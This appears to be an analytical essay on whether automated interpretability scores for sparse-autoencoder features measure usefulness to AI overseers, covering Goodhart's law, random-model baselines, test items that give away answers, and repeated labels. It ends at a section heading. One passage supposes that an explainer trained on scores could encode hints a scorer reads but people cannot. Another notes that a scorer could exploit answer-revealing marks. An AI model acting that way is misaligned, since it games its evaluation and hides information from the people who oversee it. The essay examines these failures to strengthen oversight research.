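# How interpretability research can avoid optimizing its own quality metrics

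## What do explanation scores measure, and how can a measure fail once it becomes a target?

Automated interpretability uses language models to describe, in plain words, what happens inside other language models. It is a branch of interpretability research, the study of how trained AI systems work internally. Much of its appeal lies in oversight, which means checking whether an AI system behaves, and will behave, as its developers and users intend. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) gave the field its present form in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They used GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, to write a short explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in the much smaller GPT-2 and to grade those explanations. In its announcement of the same title, OpenAI said it wanted to look inside models because their outputs may not reveal whether they rely on biased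 heuristics or engage in deception.

Automated grading let the method grow, because nobody can check hundreds of thousands of explanations by hand, let alone the millions that later projects produced. Researchers used the scores to decide which explanations to trust and which methods to prefer. The worry is that methods might score better without becoming more useful to the people who must oversee AI systems. People often conflate two versions of this worry. The score may have been a poor measure from the start, or it may have been a decent one until people, or a training process, began to optimize it. To tell these apart, we need to know exactly what the scores measure.

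### Activations, features and dictionaries

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and processes them through a stack of layers. Its activation at a layer is the list of numbers it computes there for a piece of text. Bills and colleagues explained individual neurons, which are the single entries in this list. Most neurons respond to several unrelated kinds of text, so no short description fits them. Researchers have largely moved on to features, which are units inside the model that respond to some kind of input. A feature is usually a direction in activation space, meaning a weighted mix of neurons.

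The usual tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network with an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns an activation $x$ into a much longer list of feature strengths, nearly all zero, and the decoder adds the active features together into a copy, $\hat{x}$. Researchers call the full set of features a dictionary. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) uses dictionaries of about 16,000 to 262,000 features, with fewer than 60 active at a time.

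Training an SAE means pushing on two numbers. One is reconstruction error, the distance between $x$ and $\hat{x}$, which papers often report as the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\sum \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2}{\sum \lVert x-\bar{x}\rVert^2}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the mean activation, so an FVE of 1 means a perfect copy and 0 means no improvement on always guessing the mean. Sparsity is usually measured as the average number of features active at once. There is a tradeoff between the two, since copying gets easier with more active features. Both take little compute, and neither measures whether the features can be described in words. The raw neurons reproduce an activation perfectly, yet they are the units that proved hard to describe. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch et al., 2026) points out that reconstruction error and sparsity reflect how the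 optimization went and not what the features mean. Measuring whether the features make sense to a reader requires a score for their explanations.

### The scoring pipeline

The pipeline starts by recording where each feature fires, which Paulo and colleagues did by running each SAE over ten million tokens of text. For each feature, a language model called the explainer then reads texts on which the feature is active, with the active tokens marked, and writes a label, a short explanation such as "words related to American football positions". Bills and colleagues searched 50,000 texts and showed the explainer the twenty that activated a neuron most strongly. Paulo and colleagues showed it forty short texts sampled from the whole range of activation strengths, because labels based on the top texts alone were crisp but missed much of the weaker activity.

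Finally, a language model acting as scorer receives the label and a new batch of texts, and predicts where the feature is active. It has no access to the feature itself or to the texts used to write the label. An automated interpretability score measures how accurate these predictions are. There are three main kinds of score.

In simulation, the method of Bills and colleagues, the scorer predicts a strength for every token. If $a_i$ is the true activity on token $i$ and $\hat{a}_i$ the prediction, the score is the Pearson correlation between them:

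$$r=\frac{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)(\hat a_i-\bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i(\hat a_i-\bar{\hat a})^2}}$$

The sum runs over the pooled tokens of all test texts, as Chen (2026) notes in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*. A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly with the actual activations, and 0 means no relation. Correlation ignores scale, so the scorer only has to get the pattern right. Features fire rarely, so a handful of random texts may contain no activity at all. Researchers therefore commonly test on a mixture of strongly activating texts and random ones.

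Bills and colleagues also had a more demanding test, ablation scoring, which Atkinson and Feucht (2024) describe in *Automated Interpretability*, their course notes on the subject. The researcher overwrites a neuron's activity with the values that the scorer predicted from the explanation, lets GPT-2 carry on, and measures how far its output moves from what it would have been. As a yardstick, the researcher also overwrites the neuron with its mean activity. With $D$ for the distance between two output distributions, the score is

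$$1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,[D(\text{output with predicted activity},\ \text{true output})]}{\mathbb{E}\,[D(\text{output with mean activity},\ \text{true output})]}$$

Ablation scoring tests what a unit does inside the model. An explanation that captures what the neuron contributes leaves the output nearly unchanged and scores near 1. But ablation scoring took a lot of compute and correlation seemed like a reasonable substitute, so correlation was the field's standard score from its first year.

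Paulo and colleagues made scoring cheaper again by treating a label as a yes-or-no classifier. In detection, the scorer sees whole texts, five at a time, and picks out those on which the feature is active. In fuzzing, some tokens in each text carry marks, and the scorer judges whether the marked tokens are the ones the label describes. One can turn either set of verdicts into balanced accuracy:

$$\text{BA}=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{active examples judged correctly}}{\text{all active examples}}+\frac{\text{inactive examples judged correctly}}{\text{all inactive examples}}\right)$$

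Chance is 0.5, and a scorer that answers yes to everything also gets 0.5. Some papers, including van der Ben and colleagues', report a ranking measure called AUC for the same tasks. Chance is also 0.5 for AUC, but the two measures are not interchangeable. A large part of the argument for the new scores was that they cost less. Paulo and colleagues estimated that scoring 100,000 features with the open model Llama 70b would cost about $590 by detection and $680 by fuzzing, compared with $3,600 for the cheaper form of simulation.

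Detection measures how well a scorer can use a label to find the right kind of text, while fuzzing measures how well it can find the right word. For example, a feature might fire on "stop", but only after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" leads a scorer to the right token every time, so it can do well at fuzzing, although the feature doesn't fire in most texts that contain the word. EleutherAI, the research group behind this pipeline, similarly criticized simulation because a scorer that marks "stop" in every context can still achieve a high correlation. Paulo and colleagues advise running detection and fuzzing together for this reason.

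### Animals, or plural animal names?

How much a score can miss depends on the texts in the test. Suppose a feature fires only on plural animal names, such as "wolves", "geese" and "ants". An explainer generates two candidate labels: "animals", which is too broad, and "plural animal names", which is exactly right.

We can test both labels by detection on five active texts (e.g. "Wolves crossed the frozen lake") and five inactive texts drawn at random, such as a recipe, a tax notice, a football report, a love letter and some computer code. With either label, a competent scorer marks only the five active texts as matching, so both labels score $\frac{1}{2}(5/5+5/5)=1.0$.

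If we replace the random texts with five about a single animal ("A wolf crossed the lake"), the scorer given "plural animal names" still makes no mistakes. The scorer given "animals" marks all ten texts as matches, so that label's balanced accuracy falls to $\frac{1}{2}(5/5+0/5)=0.5$, which is chance level.

| Label | Score with five random inactive texts | Score with five inactive texts about single animals |
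|---|---|---|
| "animals" | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| "plural animal names" | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The feature and the labels stayed the same. A detection score therefore measures how well a label does against a particular set of alternatives. Random text is a very easy set, because hardly any of it falls near the boundary of what a given feature responds to.

Simulation is more forgiving still. Suppose each of the ten texts in the harder test has five tokens, one of them an animal word, and count activity as simply 1 or 0. Of the fifty tokens, five are truly active. The scorer with "animals" marks ten, including the right five. The correlation works out as

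$$r=\frac{50\cdot 5-5\cdot 10}{\sqrt{5\cdot 45\cdot 10\cdot 40}}=\frac{200}{300}\approx 0.67$$

That is a fairly good score on a scale where chance is 0, but the same label scored at chance on detection. The scorer gets credit for predicting no activation on the other forty tokens, which are not animal words.

### What an overseer needs from a label

Whether the explanation "animals" is good enough depends on how it will be used. It may be fine for someone browsing a dictionary out of curiosity, but an overseer has more demanding uses for it.

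The most basic use of an explanation is to predict whether a feature will fire on untested text. All three scores give evidence about this, but only for text from roughly the same source as the test text. OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement that even high-scoring explanations could do very poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text, since they describe a correlation and not the mechanism that produces it.

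An auditor who searches a dictionary for "deception" also needs to find the features that matter without sorting through a hundred similar ones. One feature might fire whenever a story mentions a lie, and another when the model itself is about to state something false. "Deception" would be a plausible label for both. If the inactive texts were chosen at random, the label could get a perfect score for both features, as "animals" did, and the auditor would not know which one to watch.

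Explanations are hardest to use for changing a model's behaviour. Simulation, detection and fuzzing involve no intervention, so they cannot show whether suppressing a feature would stop the behaviour that its label led an engineer to expect. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang et al., 2023) distinguishes two readings of an explanation. On the observational reading, the neuron is active on all and only the texts that refer to some concept. On the interventional reading, the neuron is part of how the model uses that concept, so altering the neuron should alter the behaviour. An explanation can be right on one reading and wrong on the other. Paulo and colleagues give an example from Google's Gemma 2 model, a feature that makes the model produce words to do with reputation but has no simple description in terms of the texts that activate it. For such cases they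 propose intervention scoring, which most published comparisons do not use. It measures how much easier it is for a scorer to guess the label after reading text that the model generated with the feature altered.

The routine scores take few resources to compute, but they cover only a narrow part of the first of an overseer's jobs. Many useful measures are like that. A different problem arises when people try to raise the scores.

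### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Officials who set monetary policy rely on statistical relationships that have held in the past. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ...". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) reproduces the original. Most people know a later version from *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's article on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Strathern's wording is catchier but more absolute, since Goodhart claimed only a tendency.

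The American social scientist Donald Campbell reached the same idea independently and, according to Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, before Goodhart. Campbell's law, which Campbell (2011), a reprint of a 1976 paper, sets out for social statistics, says that the more weight a number carries in decisions, the more people will corrupt it and the more it will distort the activity it was meant to monitor. In one of Campbell's examples, a school programme in Texarkana paid outside contractors according to their pupils' gains on an achievement test, and the contractors taught the answers to items on the test. Campbell thought that achievement tests may well be valuable "under conditions of normal teaching aimed at general competence", but that they lose that value when the score becomes the goal of the teaching.

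For interpretability, the more worrying part of Campbell's law is that targeting a metric can distort the research as well as corrupt the metric. Researchers could discount unreliable scores, but if they have shaped their work to raise those scores, they may have no better dictionaries or labels to go back to.

### Four ways for the link to break

Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as what happens when optimization causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse, and they sort the causes into four types. Here, the goal $G$ is a label's usefulness to an overseer, and the proxy is a metric $M$, the label's score.

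Regressional Goodhart needs nothing more than noise. If $M = G + \text{noise}$, then choosing labels with a high $M$ also means choosing labels with lucky noise. When both parts follow a normal distribution and the noise averages zero, the expected usefulness of a label with score $m$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[G\mid M=m]=\mu+\frac{\sigma_G^2}{\sigma_G^2+\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}\,(m-\mu)$$

so with equal variances, a label two points above average in score is on average only one point above in usefulness. The interpretability case is picking the best-scoring of fifty labels for one feature: part of the winner's margin is luck with the test texts. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable. It is also mild, since a higher score still means a better label on average, and Demski and Garrabrant, in *Embedded Agency* (2019), think it the easiest of the four to correct, by discounting high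 scores in advance.

The problem stays mild only while large errors are rare enough. El-Mhamdi and Hoang study the same equation in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) and find that when the errors have a power-law distribution with a thicker tail than the goal's, the metric and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scorers. Explanation scores cannot exceed 1, so the theorem does not apply directly. But I suspect the intuition holds for any bounded score, and that a few labels with greatly inflated scores can do more harm at the top of a ranking than many with slightly inflated ones.

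Extremal Goodhart happens when optimization produces cases so extreme that the usual relationship between the measure and the goal no longer holds. Among ordinary labels, the more detailed ones probably describe their features better, but a process that keeps adding detail to raise the score may end with a bare list of words from the texts that activate the feature most. The change can be sudden, which according to Demski and Garrabrant makes extremal Goodhart harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart.

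In the causal variant, someone changes the metric, or something connected with it, without advancing the goal. Gao and colleagues give the example of chatbot answer length in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Long answers may tend to be good because informative answers are both long and good, but padding an answer doesn't make it more informative. The simplest case for explanation scores is a team that raises its detection score by switching to easier inactive texts without changing any labels.

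Adversarial Goodhart requires another party with its own aims. In the standard example, which may not be true, British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and residents bred cobras to collect the money. An explainer trained to raise its score might similarly learn to fill its labels with hints that the scorer can decode but a person cannot. Bills and colleagues took this possibility seriously enough to check that people also preferred the higher-scoring explanations. A researcher with a paper to finish can also game the score by trying several scoring set-ups and reporting the most favorable one.

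### Where the pressure acts

Pressure on explanation scores comes in at three places, and they differ in strength.

Training an explainer on the score applies the strongest optimization pressure. Paulo and colleagues list this among the purposes of scoring, as "a feedback signal for the training of explainer models". Over thousands of training steps, the explainer moves toward whatever the scorer rewards. Bills and colleagues had already optimized the unit being explained instead of the explainer. They started from a random direction in activation space, had GPT-4 explain it, adjusted the direction to correlate better with the scorer's predictions, which they held fixed, and repeated the cycle. Atkinson and Feucht report that the average score on the chosen layer was 0.718, compared with 0.147 for that layer's neurons. We can't tell from the score alone how much of this large gain reflects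 directions that the model actually uses.

Selecting labels or dictionaries by score also favors high scores, but less strongly than training on the score does. A researcher may keep the best-scoring label of several, drop features whose labels score badly, or choose one SAE over another by average score. Chen describes this last practice as common among researchers who train new dictionaries, and *C²R* (2026), which proposes a new way of training SAEs, still compares methods by automated interpretability score.

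The field can also optimize explanation scores through its selection of projects and papers. If high scores help a method get published, funded or copied, this happens slowly and without anyone deciding to do it. OpenAI more or less invited this in its 2023 announcement, when it said it hoped other researchers would develop "new techniques for generating higher-scoring explanations".

Which variant of Goodhart's law to expect depends on where the score is optimized. On Manheim and Garrabrant's account, filtering a fixed set of labels can produce only the regressional and extremal variants. The causal variant requires someone to intervene, for instance by changing the test. The adversarial variant requires another agent, which could be a research community or a capable enough explainer. Gao and colleagues judged in 2022 that the models in their experiments were too weak for adversarial strategies,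 but warned that later models might not be.

### A score that was never valid and a score that optimization spoiled

Two ideas from the theory of testing help to sort the failures. Reliability is whether a score gives the same answer when somebody repeats the measurement. Validity is whether it measures what it is meant to. Van der Ben and colleagues, who study reliability, quantify it with the intraclass correlation, the share of all variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features:

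$$\text{ICC}=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}+\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

They treat reliability as a precondition for validity, which seems right because a score that varies widely with each new sample of texts cannot be measuring a property of the feature. But a reliable score can still be invalid. The label "animals" would score 1.0 on nearly every new sample of random texts, but the score would never capture the plural.

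Agreement with human judges doesn't establish that an explanation score is valid. *C²R* reports that three annotators performed the model's task on 30 features and matched GPT-5-mini's predictions 97.3% of the time. That is good evidence that the model can replace a person at this task, but it doesn't show whether predicting well amounts to understanding the feature. Paulo and colleagues came closer to testing understanding when they asked people to rate how well 81 labels fitted particular texts. The rank correlation with those ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. These are decent figures, but the raters judged only how well a label fitted a text and didn't have to use it to predict, find or change anything in a model.

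In the animal example, nobody had trained on the score or selected for it, so Goodhart's law does not explain the failure. The score had never tracked usefulness for that distinction. In Texarkana, by Campbell's account, the test was informative under normal teaching, and paying for results made it uninformative. To show that an explanation score failed in the same way as the Texarkana test, somebody would have to measure how well it tracks usefulness among labels that nobody had selected or trained to score well, and then measure again after people have optimized for it. A low first measurement means the score was never valid, while a drop between the two is a Goodhart effect. A score that was never valid needs harder inactive texts or actual interventions, whereas one degraded by optimization may only need lower stakes, or test texts that were not used in training the explainer.

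The two failures can also reinforce each other. Suppose a developer trains an explainer on detection scores with random inactive texts. "Animals" and "plural animal names" both earn 1.0, so the explainer gains nothing from precision. If the scorer also occasionally fails to recognize "geese" as a plural, the precise label sometimes loses a point and the broad one never does. Demski and Garrabrant describe optimization as amplifying slight differences like this one between what people ask for and what they want. Before training, the explainer might have written the precise label half the time. After enough training steps, it would almost always write "animals", at a marginally higher average score.

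## Can a label score well while saying little about its feature?

A label as loose as "animals" can get a perfect score in an invented example. Several researchers have tested whether this happens with real dictionaries by removing something a good score should depend on, such as the language model's training or the label itself, and checking whether the score falls.

### Labels for a model that has learned nothing

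In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) compared trained language models with several random versions of each. They used Pythia, a family of open models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. One random version was the model before its first training step. Another replaced every weight with random noise that had the same mean and variance as the trained weights. A third kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the model's input and output, and randomized everything else. They trained separate SAEs on each version, sampled 100 features from each SAE, and had Llama 3.1 70B write the labels and score them, mainly by fuzzing.

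In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the fuzzing results for the trained and random versions overlapped, although one might expect labels for a random model's features to score near chance because the model is useless at predicting text. The detection results were similar. In the smallest model, the random versions scored lower, and earlier work on one-layer models had found that the score separated trained from random models well. The problem seems to grow with model size, which is worrying for anyone who hopes to oversee large models.

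Some individual features suggest that a random model can score comparably to a trained one because it has features that are very easy to describe. In a fully random model, one feature at layer 24 fires on the word "vegetables", and a label describing this scores 0.960. In the random model with trained embeddings, a layer-28 feature for the ampersand scores a perfect 1.000. At the same layer of the trained model, one feature's top examples are all about the company Procter & Gamble, but its label describes fragments of words and scores only 0.713. These are single cases from a small random sample.

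Such features exist because a random network still passes on structure in the text. Suppose the input $x$ is a mixture of a few components out of many, so that $x = Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are the components and $z$ is a mostly zero list of their strengths. Multiplying by a random weight matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z$$

The components now point in new directions, but the list $z$ is unchanged, and an SAE can still find it. Real networks also contain non-linear steps. In toy experiments, Heap and colleagues found that small random networks with such steps kept the sparse structure of their inputs and sometimes seemed to sharpen it. They don't settle how much of the result for language models this explains.

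Their control experiment supports the same account. They gave the trained model a new random vector for each occurrence of a token, so "vegetables" had a different vector every time it appeared. The labels then scored about as well as guessing.

One can reply that the scores were right, since the feature does fire on "vegetables" and the label predicts this, and that the model's randomness is not a flaw in the score. Heap and colleagues make much the same point, and they say their result doesn't mean SAEs learn nothing from trained models. Trained models also have plenty of simple features. In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) found that many features in RES-JB, a public set of SAEs, mostly follow simple statistics of the input text.

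The reply supports using the score to measure how predictable a feature is, but not treating a high average score as a sign that a dictionary has captured what the model learned. A dictionary of word detectors would score very well, but an overseer would learn almost nothing about the model from it that a search through the text wouldn't reveal.

The difference between trained and random models was visible in the data, but the average score hid it. Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each feature's activity spreads over different tokens. If $p_t$ is the share of a feature's activity that falls on token $t$ in its top examples, the spread is the entropy

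$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

which is 0 when all the activity falls on one token. In trained models the entropy rose from layer to layer. In random models it stayed low. This fits *Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity*, an analysis of 3.5 million features in five models, which finds that features tied to one word concentrate in layer 0. Some features of the trained Pythia model fired on many different tokens and still had labels that scored well. In the random models, by contrast, labels tended to score worse the more tokens a feature responded to. The features that combine breadth with a good score are probably the ones worth having, but a plain average gives a feature for "&" at least as much credit.

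### Random directions in a real model

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model and randomized parts of the SAE instead. Most of their tests used layer 12 of Google's Gemma 2 2B and dictionaries of 73,728 features. In one version, they fixed the decoder at random values, which made every feature's direction random. In another, they let each direction move during training but kept its cosine similarity to its random starting point at or above 0.8. In a third, they fixed the encoder at random values, so which texts activated which feature was largely random.

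They sampled 200 features from each SAE and tested each label on 50 active texts and 50 random inactive ones, an easy test that "animals" would pass. Labels averaged 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the version with directions near their random start. With a random encoder, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7.

They also compared three measures that don't involve labels. The first is the fraction of variance explained. The second, sparse probing, measures how accurately the single best feature identifies a concept such as the sentiment or language of a text. The third, causal editing, swaps feature values between examples such as "Paris" and "Tokyo" and tests whether the model then places Paris in Japan without changing other facts about Paris.

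| Version of the SAE | Variance explained | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near a random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

According to the paper's summary, the random baselines "match" trained SAEs, scoring 0.69 against 0.72 on probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. But the 0.69 comes from the SAE with fixed directions and the 0.73 from the one with directions near a random start. No single baseline did that well on both. Across all models and layers, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. The explanation scores come from a single training run, so it's unclear whether the gap between 0.90 and 0.88 is noise.

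The baseline that came closest is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point $r$ can be written as

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u$$

where $u$ is any direction perpendicular to $r$ that training happens to favour. So $d$ can reach a similarity of 0.6 with a direction that the model really uses. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activation space typically have a similarity of about $1/\sqrt{2304} \approx 0.02$. The encoder, meanwhile, was free to learn. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given true feature has practically no chance of lying within 0.8 of any of the random starting points. That is correct, but a direction can miss this mark and still carry a lot of what training taught it.

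The random encoder is a tougher test, and the explanation score did fall there. That counts in the score's favour, because most labels do badly when nothing about a feature's firing pattern comes from training. But the score barely changed under a constraint that held every feature close to an arbitrary direction.

In a separate experiment, they trained four types of SAE on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, so that they could compare the fraction of variance explained with the share of true features recovered. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four types explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, nearly all of them common ones, and the best recovered 43%. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations well while missing most of the features, including the rare ones an overseer may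 care about most.

### Test items that give away the answer

One label from the random Pythia models is harder to justify. It describes a feature at layer 16 as "Polite expressions of gratitude" and scores 0.946. In the examples that Heap and colleagues print, the feature fires on the letters "cou" in words such as "découvrir" and "couple". The explainer's examples may have included "merci beaucoup". But a label about gratitude shouldn't help the scorer pick out "couple", so the scorer probably got some of its correct answers in another way.

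Chen shows another way by scoring test items with simple rules that use neither the label nor the words of the text. Most of the data came from Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts features with their labels and scores. Chen drew 500 random features from a GPT-2 dictionary, with 1,001 stored fuzzing runs. A typical run has twenty texts on which the feature is active and five on which it isn't, and every text has some tokens marked.

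In an active text, the software that makes these items marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the highest in that text. An inactive text has no activations, so the software marks a fixed number of tokens at random positions. That number is the average count of active tokens per active text, rounded up. But the count includes weakly active tokens, which fall below the 30% threshold and aren't marked in the active texts. As a result, inactive texts have more marks, 3.6 on average compared with 1.9.

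Suppose a feature has activations of 10, 2 and 1 on three tokens in each active text and 0 on the rest. Only the token with activation 10 reaches 30% of the maximum, so each active text gets one mark. Each inactive text gets three marks, to match the number of active tokens in an active text. Anyone who notices this pattern can answer every question correctly by counting marks, whatever the label says.

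Chen's rule answers "no" if a text has the number of marks that inactive texts get and "yes" otherwise. It reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that scored the same runs and were given the label. The rule has an unfair advantage because Chen supplies the number to look for. A second rule, which infers the pattern from the unlabelled marks in a run, reached 0.905. Chen then fixed this second rule before testing it on 500 new features, where it scored 0.902 and the language models scored 0.844. On the newer Gemma 2 model, for which only 27 stored runs were available, the second rule's advantage could be chance.

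Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them. The reconstruction looks sound because the same software also reproduced the stored order of the items in all 2,030 runs.

Other test sets also reveal answers through the position of tokens or texts. Neuronpedia centres its GPT-2 texts on the token with the strongest activation, which is the middle token in 91.3% of active texts. A simulation that predicts 1 for the middle token and 0 for all others has a mean correlation of 0.732 with the true activations. EleutherAI's current software no longer centres texts by default, but it marks the same position in every inactive text, so a rule that checks this position reaches a balanced accuracy of 0.978. In OpenAI's 2023 data, the five most strongly activating texts come first in the file. Predicting 1 for every token in those five texts and 0 elsewhere gives a mean correlation of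 0.227 over 400 neurons, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations from the labels. GPT-4 couldn't have exploited this because it didn't see the order of the file, but the comparison gives a sense of how low the published correlations are.

These results don't prove that language models use the shortcuts. Chen looked at active texts with the giveaway number of marks and found that neither of two scorers was less likely to accept them. Chen also redrew the marks so that active and inactive texts followed the same pattern. The counting rule's score then fell to 0.499, which is chance, while the score from Llama 3.1 70B changed by only 0.001. So the marks had not inflated that scorer's results, and they may not explain the gratitude label either. Gemini 2.0 Flash may use the position of the peak, because it accepted active texts 24 percentage points less often when the middle token had no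 mark. The reason could instead be that texts with an off-centre peak are harder to judge.

The best evidence in favour of the scores comes from texts without the positional cue, and it clearly shows that labels carry information about their features. For 49 features, Chen cut ordinary web text at random points, so that the peak could fall anywhere. The scorer was Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answer options instead of writing text. Its simulations had a mean correlation of 0.331 with the true activations when given the feature's real label and 0.013 when given a shuffled one. The real label did better for 46 of the 49 features. A small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, also did far better with the real label, at 0.194 compared with 0.019.

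Chen's results imply that a figure such as 0.84 means little by itself. The drop in score from a real label to a shuffled one is much more informative about the label, but the usual practice of reporting one average per dictionary leaves it out. The results don't show that published rankings are wrong. Jev ranked the features in much the same order on the ordinary text as on Neuronpedia's, with a rank correlation of 0.732. That is only mildly reassuring, because the test for distorted rankings was not very sensitive. When Chen planted a positional cue for half of the features, the test missed it in all 200 attempts.

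### One label for a hundred features

A label can pass the shuffling test and still fail to identify its feature, because it may be equally true of many others. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) measures how often this happens among 722 features of Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M, which researchers had labelled by hand using only 235 distinct labels. It found that 593 features (82.1%) share their label with at least one other, and that 101 are labelled "plural nouns".

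McCann expresses the loss in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question that halves the number of candidates, so picking out one feature among 722 takes $\log_2 722 \approx 9.50$ bits. Someone who learns that the label is $a$, which $n_a$ features share, still needs another $\log_2 n_a$ bits to find the right one. Averaged over all features, the remaining uncertainty is

$$H(F\mid A)=\sum_a \frac{n_a}{722}\log_2 n_a \approx 2.85 \text{ bits}$$

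The label "plural nouns" leaves $\log_2 101 \approx 6.66$ bits open and applies to 14% of the features, so it contributes about 0.93 bits, a third of the total. "Plural animate nouns", with 36 features, adds another 0.26. The 129 labels that belong to a single feature add nothing, since $\log_2 1 = 0$. A label therefore supplies on average

$$9.50 - 2.85 = 6.65 \text{ bits}$$

or 70% of what it would take to identify the feature. Put differently, reading the label typically leaves about $2^{2.85} \approx 7$ candidates.

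A detection test can't reveal this problem, because it covers one feature at a time. The people who wrote the labels often knew more than they included in them. They recorded in separate notes that one "plural nouns" feature fires in algebra and another in several languages, but an auditor who sees only the label doesn't have that information.

The 82.1% figure may not carry over to other dictionaries. The labels come from Sparse Feature Circuits, a project that traced how groups of features carry out particular tasks, several of them grammatical. The fifteen most common labels, which together cover 326 features, all concern grammatical number or gender. Researchers studying subject-verb agreement will naturally collect many features about plurals, and a random sample from the same dictionaries would probably contain fewer repeats. McCann accepts part of this, attributing the higher rate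 of repetition in Gemma to the larger number of Gemma features from the same conceptual area.

Pooling also raises the figure. The 101 "plural nouns" features come from 18 places across two models, where a place is a combination of layer and component. An auditor who works with one dictionary at a time would face about six candidates on average, not 101. A model may also carry the same information through many layers, in which case it is reasonable for the features in those layers to share a label. The ten features labelled "she" are a better example of the problem because they are all in one place.

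The feature counts don't add up either. McCann reports 470 features from Gemma and 277 from Pythia, with one duplicate. That makes 746, not 722, and the paper doesn't account for the other 24. The share of features with a shared label would fall to 79% if all 24 had unique labels, and rise to 86% if each repeated a label that now appears only once. The main finding holds in both cases, but the decimal places in the percentages don't mean much.

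The count may also be too low, because McCann treats labels as the same only if their wording is identical. "Promotes plural verbs", "predicts plural verbs" and "promotes plural verb forms" count as three different labels. McCann expects labels written by language models to collide even more often, but has not measured this. Language models tend to write labels longer than the three words typical here, so exact repeats might well be rarer even if neighbouring features were confused just as often.

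### What the model does with a feature

The label "plural nouns" describes the text that activates a feature, while "promotes plural verbs" describes the feature's effect on the model's output. Accuracy on the first kind of claim does not guarantee accuracy on the second. Huang and colleagues found in 2023 that high-scoring explanations did not reliably predict the effects of intervening on a neuron. For example, a neuron may fire on plural nouns while the model relies on other neurons to choose between "is" and "are". An engineer who switched off that neuron to change the verbs would see no effect.

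The random Pythia models are an extreme case of the same gap. Their output is noise, so the "vegetables" feature has no sensible behaviour to influence, yet its label scores 0.960. Measuring interventions directly doesn't remove every difficulty. In Korznikov and colleagues' causal editing test, the SAE whose directions stayed near their random starting values did as well as the trained one.

### Is any of this Goodhart's law?

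None of these studies measured how well a score tracks its goal both before and after optimization, so none demonstrates a Goodhart effect. Heap and colleagues' random models got good scores although nobody had selected or trained their labels to score well, so the average score was a weak measure of learned structure from the start. Huang and colleagues' finding also reflects a limitation that was there from the start, because simulation scores never involved an intervention.

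McCann presents repeated labels as an example of Goodhart's law, arguing that an explainer under pressure to score well will drift toward generic descriptions. That prediction is reasonable for trained explainers, but the repeated labels in this data can't be evidence for it, because people wrote them by hand with no score to maximize.

Optimization played a larger part in the experiment with 3,200 artificial features, since SAEs train directly on reconstruction. Even there, recovery improved along with reconstruction, because an untrained SAE would have recovered practically none of the features. But it improved much less than one would expect from the 71%.

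The giveaways in the fuzzing items look like accidents of software design, and the language models that Chen tested mostly didn't use them. A scorer trained on such data might learn to. Chen trained a small model to predict activations on Neuronpedia's texts with the labels provided. It relied on the labels, and lost more than half of its score when Chen left them blank. But the same model trained without any labels reached 83% of the score of the version trained with them.

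## Can the scores tell a better method from a worse one?

A flawed score can still rank methods correctly. If random inactive texts raise every dictionary's score by the same amount, the best dictionary still scores highest. People who design SAEs mostly use scores to find out whether a new design beats an old one, often by a few hundredths of a point. They need reliable scores for this, because a lead of 0.02 means little if each score moves by 0.05 when someone repeats the test.

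The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures this as the share of variation that comes from stable differences between features. Suppose the true scores of features have a standard deviation of 0.10, and repeating the test adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. Then

$$\text{ICC}=\frac{0.10^2}{0.10^2+0.05^2}=0.8$$

With noise of 0.20, the ICC drops to 0.2. By the usual convention, values below 0.5 are poor and values of 0.75 or more are good. A low ICC can result from a noisy test or from features that hardly differ.

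### Scoring the same features again

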